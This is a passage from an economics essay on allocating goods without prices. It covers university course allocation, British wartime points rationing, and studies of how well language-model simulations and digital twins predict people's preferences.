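But the reports were far from complete. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) summarises the shortcomings that Budish and Kessler found:

- On average, students gave values to only half of the 25 courses.
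- There were 300 pairs they could have adjusted. The average student adjusted 1.08 of them, and at least half of the students adjusted none.
- About 16 percent of students would have preferred a different schedule. For these students, the typical loss was 13 percent of the schedule's value.

Some students may have made no adjustments because they valued each course separately. More probably, many found the task too difficult or tedious. Students also had more trouble saying how much they liked a course than which of two courses they liked better. This is a problem for any planner that wants to replace purchases with questionnaires, because rankings alone don't reveal trade-offs.

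A points auction also requires students to report numbers, so Budish's method could still improve on it. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* proposes to make reporting easier by asking each student to choose between two schedules at a time instead of putting numbers on their preferences. Software would select the most useful comparisons.

University rules can also hide trade-offs that prices would otherwise reveal. Many universities give some students priority, such as final-year students who need a course to graduate. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* adapts Budish's method to these rules by charging different prices to students with different priority. At all but one priority level, a course is either free or unaffordable. Most students therefore face few positive prices they can afford, so their choices reveal few trade-offs.

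The number of seats is fixed when students choose, so these experiments don't test whether universities would expand the courses that students want. A school could use the token prices to decide which courses to expand. If a finance course takes up most of a student's budget every term, students are clearly willing to give up other courses for it, and a second class might be worthwhile. But the school pays its lecturers in dollars and tokens buy only courses, so token prices can't show whether students would rather have the second class or lower fees.

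## Wartime points rationing: equal allowances and planned output

From December 1941 the British government gave nearly everyone an equal allowance of points to spend on scarce foods. Unlike Feeding America or a university, it controlled how much of those foods the country produced and imported. It could therefore have used people's purchases to decide what to supply, but it mostly used them to share out what was available.

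### How the points worked

For staples such as butter, sugar and bacon, each person got a fixed ration from the shop where they had registered. Fixed rations worked badly for canned salmon, because supplies were small and tastes varied. The points scheme let people choose instead. According to the Ministry of Food's *Rationing in the United Kingdom* (1949), adults and children each received 16 points every four weeks at first, and between 20 and 32 in later years. Each food required a set number of points per pound in addition to its price in money. Shoppers could use their points at any shop that had the food, but unused points expired after four weeks.

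Hansard (1941), the record of Parliament, shows that the American canned meats Spam, Mor and Treet initially required 16 points a pound. Baked beans required 4. Someone could therefore use a month's points for one pound of Spam or four pounds of beans.

The points then travelled back up the supply chain. According to Richard Hammond's *Food* (1951), the official history, shopkeepers cut out the coupons and exchanged them at the local food office for vouchers, which they sent to a wholesaler with their next order. The wholesaler used the vouchers to order from its own suppliers, and so on until they reached the Ministry, which cancelled them. Traders could spend points on any points food they had a licence to sell (Hansard, 1942), so a shopkeeper who had taken 1,000 points for beans could order 1,000 points' worth of salmon. If customers switched from beans to salmon, orders would therefore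 switch too.

The Ministry of Food had to find the right points prices by trial and error, much as Lange's board would have done. In March 1942 it told shoppers in a public notice, *Changes in Point Values*, that it could "adjust the Point values as necessary to balance demand with supply". In February 1947 John Strachey, the Minister of Food, told Parliament that points values had always been "moved up and down each month" (Hansard, 1947). Two days later his deputy, Edith Summerskill, said it was "simple arithmetic" that the Ministry raised a food's points price if there was a run on it and lowered the price if the food stayed on the shelves (Hansard, 1947).

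In practice many prices hardly moved. The best canned salmon stayed at 32 points a pound from March 1942 to May 1947, and baked beans in tomato sauce stayed at 4 for the first three years.

### Economists against food administrators

The idea came from economists who advised the War Cabinet. Early in 1941 they worried that wages were rising while there was less and less to buy. They suggested either capping each person's total spending on food, which they preferred, or copying a German points system.

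Most of the Ministry's officials and trade advisers disliked both ideas. To them, rationing meant guaranteeing everyone a fixed quantity, and they thought this required tying each customer to one shop. When the economists went to the Ministry's wartime offices in Colwyn Bay, Wales, to explain the points scheme, a committee there objected that the Ministry would not get reliable information quickly enough to set the prices, that stocks were too small to absorb a sudden rush, and that shoppers would trudge from shop to shop looking for what they wanted. The committee proposed putting foods into six groups and rationing each group through registered shops.

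The economists replied that a high enough points price would prevent a run on any food, and that anyone who thought the price worth paying could then get some. They also pointed out that six more registrations per person would overwhelm the local food offices. Every director in charge of a type of food still opposed the economists. One memorandum described the number of coupons as "colossal" and cutting them out as "dreadful to contemplate".

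The economists won by persuading Sir John Anderson, the minister who chaired the committee that decided the matter. Anderson argued that if points failed, the government could fall back on group rationing, but not the other way round, because group rationing would commit the Ministry to guaranteed supplies. In September 1941 the War Cabinet approved a trial with canned meat, fish and beans.

Hammond sides firmly with the economists and says that their opponents seemed unable to grasp how the scheme would work. But the objection about information was serious, and the scheme's first year tested it. It resembles Hayek's doubt about whether a central board could adjust prices fast enough.

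### Finding the price of salmon

The Ministry of Food's *Food Facts No.67 Point rationing for a number of foods* (1941) gave 17 November as the scheme's start date. The Ministry first had to get 80 million pounds of food to some 250,000 shops, according to the International Labour Office's *Food Control in Great Britain* (March 1942). Some of the food passed through derelict factories and at least one disused coal mine, and much of it arrived late. The Ministry postponed the start to 1 December and halved the points for the shortened first period.

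Shoppers rushed to the shops, and some spent all their points on the first day. They wanted salmon and left the canned sausage meat on the shelves, although both cost 16 points. Two weeks later the Ministry raised salmon to 24 and cut sausage meat to 8. More changes followed:

| Points per pound | 1 Dec 1941 | 15 Dec 1941 | 9 Mar 1942 | 4 May 1942 | 29 June 1942 | 13 Dec 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
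| Salmon, grade I | 16 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Salmon, grade III | 16 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Luncheon meat | 16 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Sausage meat | 16 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Beans in gravy | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Allowance per person* | 16 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 |

The Ministry at first required the same number of points for the best and worst salmon. A year later, a pound of the best required as many points as eight pounds of the worst. The ratio partly reflected how much more people liked good salmon, without anyone having to ask them, but it also reflected how much of each grade was available.

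Some of the early prices reflected unfamiliarity more than taste. Canned sausage meat was new to Britain, and newspapers had to explain that a can labelled "Pork Sausage" contained sausage meat rather than sausages. The International Labour Office also points out that raising a price between periods didn't help people who shopped late, because the first customers still had the widest choice until the price changed.

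Officials could be slow to act even when someone told them a price was wrong. In February 1942 a member of Parliament asked the Ministry to cut the points price of grade III salmon to stimulate demand, and the Ministry's spokesman replied that there was no need (Hansard, 1942). The price stayed at 24 points until the end of June, but by December it had fallen to 4. Larger supplies may explain some of the fall, but probably not all, because this grade already made up much of the salmon on sale in February.

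### How one wrong price spoiled another

The worst early problem was with dried fruit, which the Ministry added to the scheme in January 1942. By April, wholesalers who sold many kinds of food were ordering twice as much as the Ministry could supply. But wholesalers who sold only dried fruit ordered the usual amount, and the fruit was not selling especially fast in the shops.

Hammond traces the problem to salmon and canned meat. Their points prices were still too low, so people wanted more than there was. The officials in charge of these foods protected their stocks by giving each wholesaler a quota based on its pre-war trade, instead of raising the prices far enough. Wholesalers then used the vouchers they could not spend on fish or meat to order fruit.

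Suppose a wholesaler has 1,000 points and its customers want to spend 600 on salmon and 400 on fruit. The Ministry lets it have only 300 points' worth of salmon. The wholesaler spends the leftover 300 points on fruit, which raises its fruit order to 700 points. If the Ministry doubled the points price of salmon and customers still wanted to spend 600 points on it, the same cans would take all 600 points. The fruit order would then fall to 400 points, the amount customers wanted to spend.

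Officials looked for the cause of the extra orders in dried fruit itself. Someone suggested consulting the economists, but the Ministry preferred the judgment of people with practical experience. Between March and the end of June, it raised most dried fruit from 6 points a pound to 16. If spillover from salmon caused the extra orders, the increase made fruit seem scarcer than people's own choices would have.

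The Ministry then stopped using vouchers to determine who got what, and used fixed allocations for points foods generally. When the price and quantity officials set didn't match, shopkeepers had to decide which customers went without. Hammond concludes that the original plan had not broken down but "had simply never been tried" across the whole scheme. That description is fair, though Hammond admits that a more flexible scheme might also have failed. In *British Wartime Food Control* (1962), Hammond wrote again that the way the Ministry ran the scheme frustrated its inventors' intentions.

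### A currency with no small change

The smallest possible price change was one point, a twentieth or a twenty-fourth of a person's four-week allowance. Hammond compares this to an economy where nobody may spend more than £1 a month and the smallest coin is a shilling, a twentieth of a pound.

Low points prices were the hardest to adjust finely. Beans in gravy cost 2 points a pound in May 1942, so the smallest possible cut halved their price. Salmon was also hard to adjust, because it came in quarter-pound cans as well. To keep the prices of all the cans in proportion, the Ministry had to change the price of a pound by at least 4 points. In practice, it needed a change of 8 to make any difference, which was a quarter of the price when salmon cost 32 points a pound.

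People who lived alone had the hardest time. For most of the war, a pound of the best salmon took more points than one person's allowance, and they could neither save points for the next period nor pool them with a family. The Ministry kept the points price of canned milk low partly for their sake. But people wanted more milk than was available at that price, so whether someone living alone got any depended on the grocer.

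The points were so coarse because officials wanted a simple scheme. When the United States began rationing canned food in 1943, it gave people 48 points a month and set point prices such as 15 for beans and 21 for peaches, according to the newspaper report *Rationing of Canned Foods* (1943). One American point was therefore half as large a share of the monthly allowance as one British point.

### Biscuits that could not follow demand

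Biscuits show why the size of a price change mattered. They went stale in the shops if their points price was too high, and shopkeepers kept them "under the counter" for favoured customers if it was too low. Sweet biscuits joined the scheme in August 1942 at 4 points a pound. The price stayed at 4 until June 1943, when it rose to 6, and it rose again to 8 in September. The Ministry never tried a price of 5, which might have been right for a while.

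Finer prices alone would not have solved this. The Ministry planned biscuit production by region to save transport, but the points price was the same everywhere. If one region had too many biscuits and another too few, any single price would leave stale biscuits in the first or queues in the second, unless someone moved biscuits between them.

The more basic difficulty was that demand had little influence on how many biscuits factories made. Around the time the scheme began, the Ministry decided how much of various manufactured foods the country should produce in 1942. Hammond says these figures relied largely on guesswork. The Ministry also decided to fix each manufacturer's output of points foods in advance rather than let it adjust to what people bought. Hammond suspects officials mainly wanted to make the scheme foolproof. During 1942 they limited the output of canned beans and especially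 biscuits in this way.

The points prices contained information that could have improved these plans. From September 1943, plain biscuits were priced at 4 points a pound, sweet ones at 8 and chocolate-covered ones at 16. If each kind just sold out at its price, shoppers were willing to give up four pounds of plain biscuits for one of chocolate. A planner could have compared this ratio with the flour, sugar, fat, labour and shipping that each kind required. If a pound of chocolate biscuits used only twice as much of these inputs as a pound of plain ones, the factories should have made more chocolate biscuits and fewer plain ones.

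Ships and workers were scarce during the war, so there were good reasons to limit total production. But demand can still decide the mix of goods within such a limit, as it did in the three-person economy with its fixed supply of energy.

### When the accounts drifted away from the shops

In September 1943 the Ministry replaced vouchers with accounts. It feared that traders would hoard vouchers and suddenly spend them all, and hoped accounts would show exactly how many points each trader had. Hammond argues that this fear was misplaced, because the Ministry could always raise prices or issue fewer points.

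Under the new system, a wholesaler had to wait eight weeks after a shop made a sale before it could spend the points. The Ministry therefore had to lend wholesalers and chain stores enough points to cover the delay. Officials expected the points these firms already held to cover about half of it, so they first estimated the need at four weeks' worth. When they corrected this, they gave independent shops extra credit but forgot that chain-store branches needed it too.

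Hammond works out the consequences for a chain store's head office and a wholesaler that both normally handled 40,000 points every four weeks. After the first eight weeks, the chain could order 50,000 points' worth of food in four weeks. The wholesaler could order 80,000 because the independent shops it supplied had extra points to spend, even though customers of the chain and of the independents might have bought exactly the same food.

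Chains with low stocks soon ran short of points. Between June 1944 and April 1945, more than half of chains received emergency grants of points, compared with an eighth of independent shops. Chains also sold less points-rationed food than their number of registered customers would suggest. The Ministry attributed this to customers' preferences, though its own mistake must have caused at least part of it.

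Traders now had so many loose points that the Ministry could not let their orders decide how much food it released. The accounts thus gave the Ministry another reason to fix supplies centrally, and shoppers' purchases had even less effect on those supplies.

### What better computation would fix

A computer could have solved the problem of coarse prices. If everyone's points had been on a card, salmon could have cost 27.3 points a pound, and shops in different regions could have charged different prices. The computer could also have credited wholesalers as soon as shops sold the food, which would have removed the eight-week delay and the need for loans. But someone living alone would still have needed permission to save points for a large can.

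Faster data would have helped less with dried fruit. Officials already knew that wholesalers' orders had soared while shop sales had not, but they could not see how the prices of all the foods affected each other. A program that calculated the prices together, using shop sales instead of wholesalers' orders, would probably have found that salmon was priced too low. It would still have required data on people's purchases, and stocks large enough to last while it searched for the right prices.

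Official reluctance is harder to remove, because officials sometimes chose a price they knew was wrong. In 1942 the Ministry planned to make people exchange points for tokens before eating in a restaurant. The official mainly responsible accepted that one point for a meal was far too low, but kept that price because a higher one would make the scheme unpopular, so a better estimate of the right price would not have changed the decision. The Ministry had 200 million celluloid tokens made but never used them, and sent them to be ground down in 1944.

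Officials were reluctant to change prices partly because traders complained whenever a cut left them short of points. Suppose a shop pays 2,400 points for 100 pounds of salmon, and the Ministry then cuts the price from 24 points a pound to 16. The shop gets back only 1,600 points and can't restock fully. A computer could have dealt with the complaint by automatically refunding the other 800 points.

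Britain fixed output by choice, not because it lacked computing power. A computer can use points prices to work out which biscuits to make, but only if the planner allows it. The scheme is weak evidence against a price-guided planner because Britain never let purchases guide production. But it shows that a government can have an equal allowance, free choice and roughly sensible prices, and still ignore those prices when it plans output.

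### Points were spent alongside money

British shoppers had two limits on what they could buy, points and money, so their choices are harder to interpret than those of people limited only by a flat transfer would be. Suppose a can of salmon requires 16 points and 24 pence, and a can of beans 4 points and 12 pence. A well-off shopper runs out of points first, so she gives up four cans of beans for each can of salmon. A poor shopper runs out of money first, so he gives up only two. Total sales combine choices made at these two rates, and the poor shopper's unspent points have no effect on them.

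Money limited what some people bought under ordinary rationing. When bacon rationing began in 1940, the International Labour Office reports, many people could not afford their full ration. Money probably mattered less under points rationing, because officials found that people spent nearly all their points.

The points also covered a narrow range of foods, none of them essential. Bread was cheap and plentiful for most of the war, and other staples had their own rations. Purchases could show how much salmon people would give up for beans, but not what they would give up for better housing or more heating.

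Bread rationing began in July 1946, and the Ministry let people exchange bread coupons for points and vice versa, so they could compare bread with the foods sold on points. In October it began to ask for two bread coupons per point, and in December it stopped giving points for bread coupons, though people could still exchange a point for a bread coupon. These changes suggest that many people valued their last loaf less than a little more canned food. The Ministry could have responded by cutting the bread allowance and using the saved wheat or shipping for other foods, but it stopped the exchange of bread coupons for points instead.

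## How well a planner could learn wants without consumer markets

British shoppers at least had points to spend. A planner without consumer markets would hand Ana her bread, swims and theatre tickets directly, and would have to find out what she wants in some other way. In the twentieth century, officials would have had to guess. An AI planner could interview everyone at length, watch how they use what they get, and build a model of each person to predict what they would choose.

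### Averages, individuals and new goods

A firm that runs a swimming pool needs to know how many people will come at a given price, but not which people, because they decide that themselves. A planner that assigns goods has to know both how many people want each good and who they are.

Suppose a planner learns that Dina, Emil and Faye would together spend half their money on A, and correctly makes 75 units of A and 150 of B. If it doesn't know how the three differ, it can only give each of them 25 of A and 50 of B. Emil would have bought exactly this, but Dina would have bought 40 of A and 20 of B, and Faye 10 of A and 80 of B. The basket costs 100 per person. With the utility functions from the Eisenberg-Gale example, Dina and Faye would each be just as well off with 82 to spend themselves. The planner therefore wastes about 12 percent of the three budgets, even though its averages are exactly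 right.

The planner must also predict how people will react to goods they have never tried, without putting those goods on sale to see who buys them.

### Asking people

A planner can use a choice experiment to estimate how many swims an evening at the theatre is worth to people. Researchers show people pairs of packages that differ in several ways at once, and ask which they would take. Suppose that adding a swim to a package raises the share of people who choose it by 4 percentage points, and adding an evening at the theatre raises it by 20. The evening is then worth roughly five swims to the average person. If the planner instead asked Ana to rate the evening out of ten, her answer wouldn't show how many swims it is worth to her.

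But people don't have to spend money or live with the results when they give these answers, so they can easily overstate what they would buy. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) analysed 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans said how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the average was 4.0, and it barely varied between products. If people bought things this readily, almost every new product would succeed.

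### Predicting averages

Maier and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the people in these surveys. They gave a model a product description and told it to answer as a person of a certain age, income and so on. When they asked for a number, the model nearly always answered 3. So they had it answer in words, such as "I'd probably buy it", and used software to compare the answer with reference statements for each point on the scale.

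This worked much better. The simulated consumers ranked the products almost as people did, with a correlation about 90 percent as high as the one between two halves of the human panel. But the model was matching what people said they would buy, not what they bought. Maier and colleagues, two of whom work for Colgate-Palmolive, acknowledge that simulated consumers can't fully capture budget constraints.

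Gupta and Kamble (2026), in *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data*, gave five recent language models records of how shoppers had browsed 1,000 products in each of two datasets. They asked the models to predict how often shoppers bought each product, without showing them any sales figures. The best model's predictions correlated with actual purchases 85 to 89 percent as strongly as those of conventional statistical models trained on thousands of products with known sales. For predicting which products people put in their carts, the figure was 66 percent, and ranking the products by a single browsing statistic worked better than any of the language models.

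Predicting the effect of a change is harder. Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) at Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, built simulated shoppers from records of real visits and let them browse two designs of the same shop. Their paper, *SimGym*, reports that the simulated shoppers correctly predicted 77 percent of the time which design would lead people to put more in their carts, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

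The best predictions of averages in opinion surveys are now quite accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested several models on questions put to European populations. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5's error was equivalent to about 3 percent of respondents choosing a different answer. A planner could work with errors of that size, at least for the kinds of questions used in surveys.

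### Predicting one person

To predict individuals, researchers build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as if they were a particular person after reading a lot about them. For an early and influential study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the first version of the study, the twins matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

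A year later, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that other researchers could use to build and test twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. On questions the researchers had held back, the twins were 71.7 percent accurate, compared with 81.7 percent for people who answered the same questions again and 59.2 percent for random guessing.

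Participants also said whether they would buy 40 products at randomly chosen prices. The twins bought less as prices rose, as people do, but they were less likely to take a product when it was free than when it had a low price. A planner that gives everything away would be asking the twins about free products.

The questions that Toubia and colleagues held back came from well-known experiments, which were probably described in the language models' training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their digital twins on 164 measures.

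| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 basic facts did. The extra answers did help somewhat in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, which is what the correlation measures.

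A planner could correct a twin that always guesses too high, but couldn't add information the twin lacks. With a correlation of r, even perfectly corrected predictions remove only a fraction r² of the squared error from treating everyone as average, or 4 percent if r is 0.20. In the three-person economy, the waste from standard baskets is roughly proportional to the squared error, so twins with that correlation would reduce the waste from about 12 percent of the budgets to a little over 11 percent.

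The twins also missed the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations. Asking eight to ten random people would give the planner an error of about the same size. Asking more people would reduce that error, but adding more twins wouldn't, because their errors are in the same direction.

Park and colleagues have since repeated their study with Claude Opus 5.5, with more encouraging results. Twins based on both an interview and a survey gave the same answer as the person 72.8 percent of the time. Guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, and people matched their own answers 79.5 percent of the time, so the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between those two rates. On questions with ordered answers, the twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.64 with people's, which would remove roughly 40 percent of the squared error.

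Much of the difference from Peng's results probably comes from the questions. The social survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people also discuss in a long interview, while many of the newer studies put people in unfamiliar situations. Interviews alone did about as well as written surveys alone (69.4 against 69.3 percent), so conversation seems useful mainly as an addition to surveys.

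Participants also played games about sharing and trust with real money at stake. The interviews and surveys didn't help the twins predict how people played. The twins' average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with only basic facts, compared with 0.21 for people who played again. The twins behaved too much like people who care only about their own winnings. These games are very different from choosing between swims and plays, but they are the part of the study in which people's choices cost them money.

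Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that newer models and richer information did not consistently reduce the number of people researchers had to ask. They also found that twins could reproduce average results while revealing little about which people differed from the average. None of these studies gave the twins years of consumption records for the people they represented. Such records would probably help a planner more than a personality test.

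### Goods that people have not tried

Predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar questions and products. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reviews earlier tests of simulated survey panels. In one, the simulated panel came within about 4 percentage points of people's answers to a question that pollsters often ask, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. In another, GPT-3.5 overestimated by a factor of about three how much extra people would pay for a laptop with a built-in projector, though a later model, GPT-4o, gave estimates close to people's own.

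Maier and colleagues think their method worked because the internet is full of people discussing toothpaste and similar products, but there is no such discussion of a product that doesn't exist yet. In some tests, the "new" good is also very similar to the old ones. A model that has seen the sales of 60 kinds of trousers may predict the sales of another 40 quite well, but this is little evidence that it could predict demand for the wave pool.

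Simulated people also do poorly when a choice involves several features. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published choice experiments on political questions, such as housing and climate agreements, with language models in place of people. The models sometimes got the direction of an effect right, but they were poor at predicting its size, how it differed between groups, and what any individual chose. The planner most needs the sizes, because they distinguish four swims from six. The researchers used cheaper models, mostly from 2024, so current ones may do better. But the original results may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier.

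### Watching what people do

The planner could watch what people do instead of asking them what they want. Social media companies already do this. Twitter showed users the posts it predicted they would click on, reply to or share, and it had an enormous number of past clicks to learn from.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with one that showed the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them.

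More clicks would not have solved this, because people give up almost nothing when they click. Someone can click on insults without being willing to give up anything for more of them. Purchases can also go against what people say they want, as with betting, but the buyer at least has to give up something else.

Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but might have shown them more posts they already agreed with. A planner that combined clicks with stated preferences would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

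People sometimes make a sacrifice to get something that has no price. If swims are free and Ana queues for an hour to get one, the swim is worth at least an hour to her. A planner could therefore learn a good deal from queues, but queueing wastes time. When Ana pays 10 for a swim, someone else can then spend the money, whereas nobody else gains the hour she spends in a queue.

### What it costs to choose for someone else

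Presents are a small-scale example of one person choosing goods for another. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) asked students what their presents were worth to them. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the average present was worth 83.9 percent of its price, close to the 82 percent for Dina and Faye's standard basket. Presents from parents and partners were worth more relative to their price than those from aunts, uncles and grandparents, who probably knew the students' tastes less well and were more likely to give cash.

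The average gives every present equal weight, whatever its price. In total, givers had paid just over $20,000 for 246 presents that recipients valued at about $19,000, a much smaller percentage loss than the average. Givers may take more care over expensive presents, or know better what the recipient wants when they buy one.

Other economists disputed even this loss. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found that more than half of the people they surveyed valued a present above its price. Waldfogel replied that they had asked about only three presents per person, so people may have picked their favourites, and a follow-up study put the average valuation at 92.9 percent of the price. John List and Jason Shogren objected that all these valuations were hypothetical. They used an auction that gave people a reason to answer truthfully and found that presents created value, according to the think tank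 Bruegel.

A present can be worth more to the recipient than it cost because someone chose it with care, or because the recipient would never have thought of buying it. An AI planner might find things people would not have thought of buying, but the goods it allocates are unlikely to have much sentimental value. The planner would probably also know most people less well than their parents do, at least at first.

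Trials that compare cash with goods are better evidence about government transfers. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2014) studied a Mexican programme that gave some poor villages boxes of ten foods and others cash. The boxes did not change total food consumption any more than cash did, partly because most households would have eaten more food than the box contained anyway. An earlier version of the paper found that households given cash did not spend it on vices.

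The boxes had more effect on which foods people ate. Households would have bought some of the ten foods anyway, but they got more of others than they would have chosen. They could largely correct a bad box by changing what they bought with the rest of their money. If everything came in the box, they would have no money to do this, and the planner's mistakes would harm them more. They could still swap foods with their neighbours, but the swaps would create exchange rates, and a planner that used those rates would be relying on a consumer market again.

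The boxes did better than cash at keeping food prices down. A delivery of food adds to a village's supply, while cash only adds to demand. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, found that food prices were lower in villages that received boxes than in those that received cash, which helped everyone who bought food there. J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico* adds that the difference came entirely from remote villages, where few shops compete. Direct provision therefore has an advantage where sellers are slow to respond to demand, even if the planner doesn't know people's tastes any better.

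### When asking is free

The people in these studies have all answered honestly, and they had little reason not to, because their answers didn't affect what goods they received. People answering a planner would have more reason to misstate their wants, because the planner would use their answers to decide what to send them.

Suppose Ana would give up five swims for the last seat at a theatre, and Ben would give up two. The planner asks each of them how many swims the seat is worth and gives it to whoever names the higher number. Both have reason to say a thousand, so the planner can't tell who wants the seat more. People who answer honestly get fewer seats.

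In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction in which bidders can't gain by lying about how much they want something, whatever the others bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana and Ben bid for a seat in swims, and it is worth five swims to Ana and two to Ben. If both bid honestly, Ana gets the seat and gives up two swims. If Ben exaggerates and bids six, he wins but has to give up five swims for a seat worth two to him. If Ana bids one, she loses a seat she could have had for two.

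But Ana and Ben can bid only because they already have swims they are free to give up. The auction replaces the ticket price but still relies on a budget.

Other methods don't need payments. For example, people could take turns choosing. Nobody gains by lying, because each person does best by taking what they most want from what's left. But if Ben's turn comes first, he takes the seat, and Ana can't show that she wants it more. The limits are stricter for decisions that affect everyone, such as which design of pool to build. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if any of three or more options could win, and people may rank them in any order, the only rule that doesn't use chance and never rewards lying is to let one person decide.

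In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein found a cleverer solution by linking many decisions together. Suppose people are very keen to go to the theatre on about one evening in five. The planner could let Ana say "very keen" on only 6 evenings out of 30. If she exaggerates tonight, she has one fewer left for an evening when she really means it, so she does best by being roughly honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that with enough separate decisions of this kind, the outcome comes close to the one the planner would choose if it knew what people wanted.

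The planner has to know beforehand how often people are very keen. And if Ana has separate claims for the theatre and for swims, she can't show how many swims she would give up for a play. To show that, she would need claims she could use on either. If everyone got the same number of claims and could use them on anything, the claims would in effect be a flat transfer.

Relying on behaviour instead of asking people what they want might not avoid the problem. If people knew that watching trailers got them theatre tickets, some would leave trailers playing all day, but they might do this less than theory predicts. In one study by Peng and colleagues, the twins were more likely than the real people to choose what to watch online to influence later recommendations. The planner could also notice when someone who begged for a ticket leaves the seat empty. But if Ana does turn up, the planner learns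 only that she thought the play was worth the trip.

### If the markets closed

Most of these predictions rely on markets, even when the model isn't given any prices. Language models learn what people want partly from reviews, forum posts and articles by people who spent their own money. A review that says a pair of headphones is "not worth $40" helps a model estimate what the reviewer would give up for them. People would stop writing such comments after headphones had been free for a few years.

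Models that predict sales often depend on past sales more directly. Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, used GPT-5-mini to estimate how likely 50 types of customer were to buy trousers from the clothing chain H&M. In one example, the estimated chance that a young customer would buy a pair of jeans was 95 percent at $12 and 64 percent at $20. Both estimates are too high, because most people who look at jeans in a shop don't buy them.

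Huang and Wang therefore used past sales to decide how much weight to give each type of customer and to correct the model's overly optimistic predictions. For trousers not in that data, the corrected model's predictions of daily sales were off by 1.38 pairs on average. Without the correction, the error was 1.44, the same as for a simpler statistical model. *MALLES* (2026) also trains its simulated consumers on real sales before testing them on unfamiliar brands.

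These records would start to go out of date when markets closed. Suppose the correlation between how much people want each good in one year and the next is 0.95, and changes build up steadily. After ten years, the correlation with the original records would be about 0.6, and the records would explain little more than a third of the differences in what people want. Old sales also reflect old incomes. When Dina had most of the money, the economy made 106.5 units of A, but with equal budgets it should make 75. A planner that learned from total sales before the transfers began would make too much of whatever rich people liked.

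New records might not help. If the planner books two swims a week for Ana, its records will show that she swims twice a week. It could vary her bookings and see when she stops turning up, but it would learn only when she has had enough.

A planner could keep its predictions up to date with a little real shopping. Each month, it could pick 1,000 people at random, give them ordinary budgets and let them buy what they liked at prices that reflected costs. If people's tastes varied as much as Dina, Emil and Faye's, the sample's average share of spending on A would be within about 1.5 percentage points of the whole population's, 19 times out of 20. The planner could also offer these shoppers a visit to the wave pool and see what they gave up for it.

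The best version of a planner without consumer markets seems to be one that keeps a small market, where a sample of shoppers buy goods and the planner uses their purchases to predict what everyone else wants. It would be good at deciding how many theatres to build but much worse at deciding who should get the tickets, because it would still have to predict most people's individual tastes. It would also miss unusual wants. If one person in 10,000 would love to own a harpsichord, a sample of 1,000 shoppers would probably not include anyone who buys one.

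## Wants that purchases do not show

Purchases show only what people give up money for, whether a planner watches 1,000 sample shoppers or rival firms serve everyone. Ana pays nothing for the map on her phone and can't buy clean air for her street. Ben places bets at night that he regrets in the morning. Planners and firms both need other evidence about such wants.

### Free goods

When a good is free, using it shows only that people value it at more than nothing. Researchers can learn more by offering people money to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, paid some participants to give up Facebook, but only if they stayed off it. The median user needed about $48 to give it up for a month.

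Surveys with no real payments gave far larger figures for other services. According to MIT Sloan, the median user would want $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) described the search engine figure as hard to believe. But someone could give that answer honestly, because a person's income doesn't limit how much compensation they can ask for. Ana lives on 12,000 a year, so she could ask for 17,530 to go without search engines but could never pay that much. Her answer doesn't show what she would give up to keep them.

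A newer survey covers AI chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the median user wanted about $11, but the average was $124.50 because a minority wanted hundreds of dollars. For 115 million users, that average implies a benefit of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Using the median instead would give only about $16 billion. By July 2026 the estimate had risen to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, because more people were using the tools, although the average user valued them slightly less than in March.

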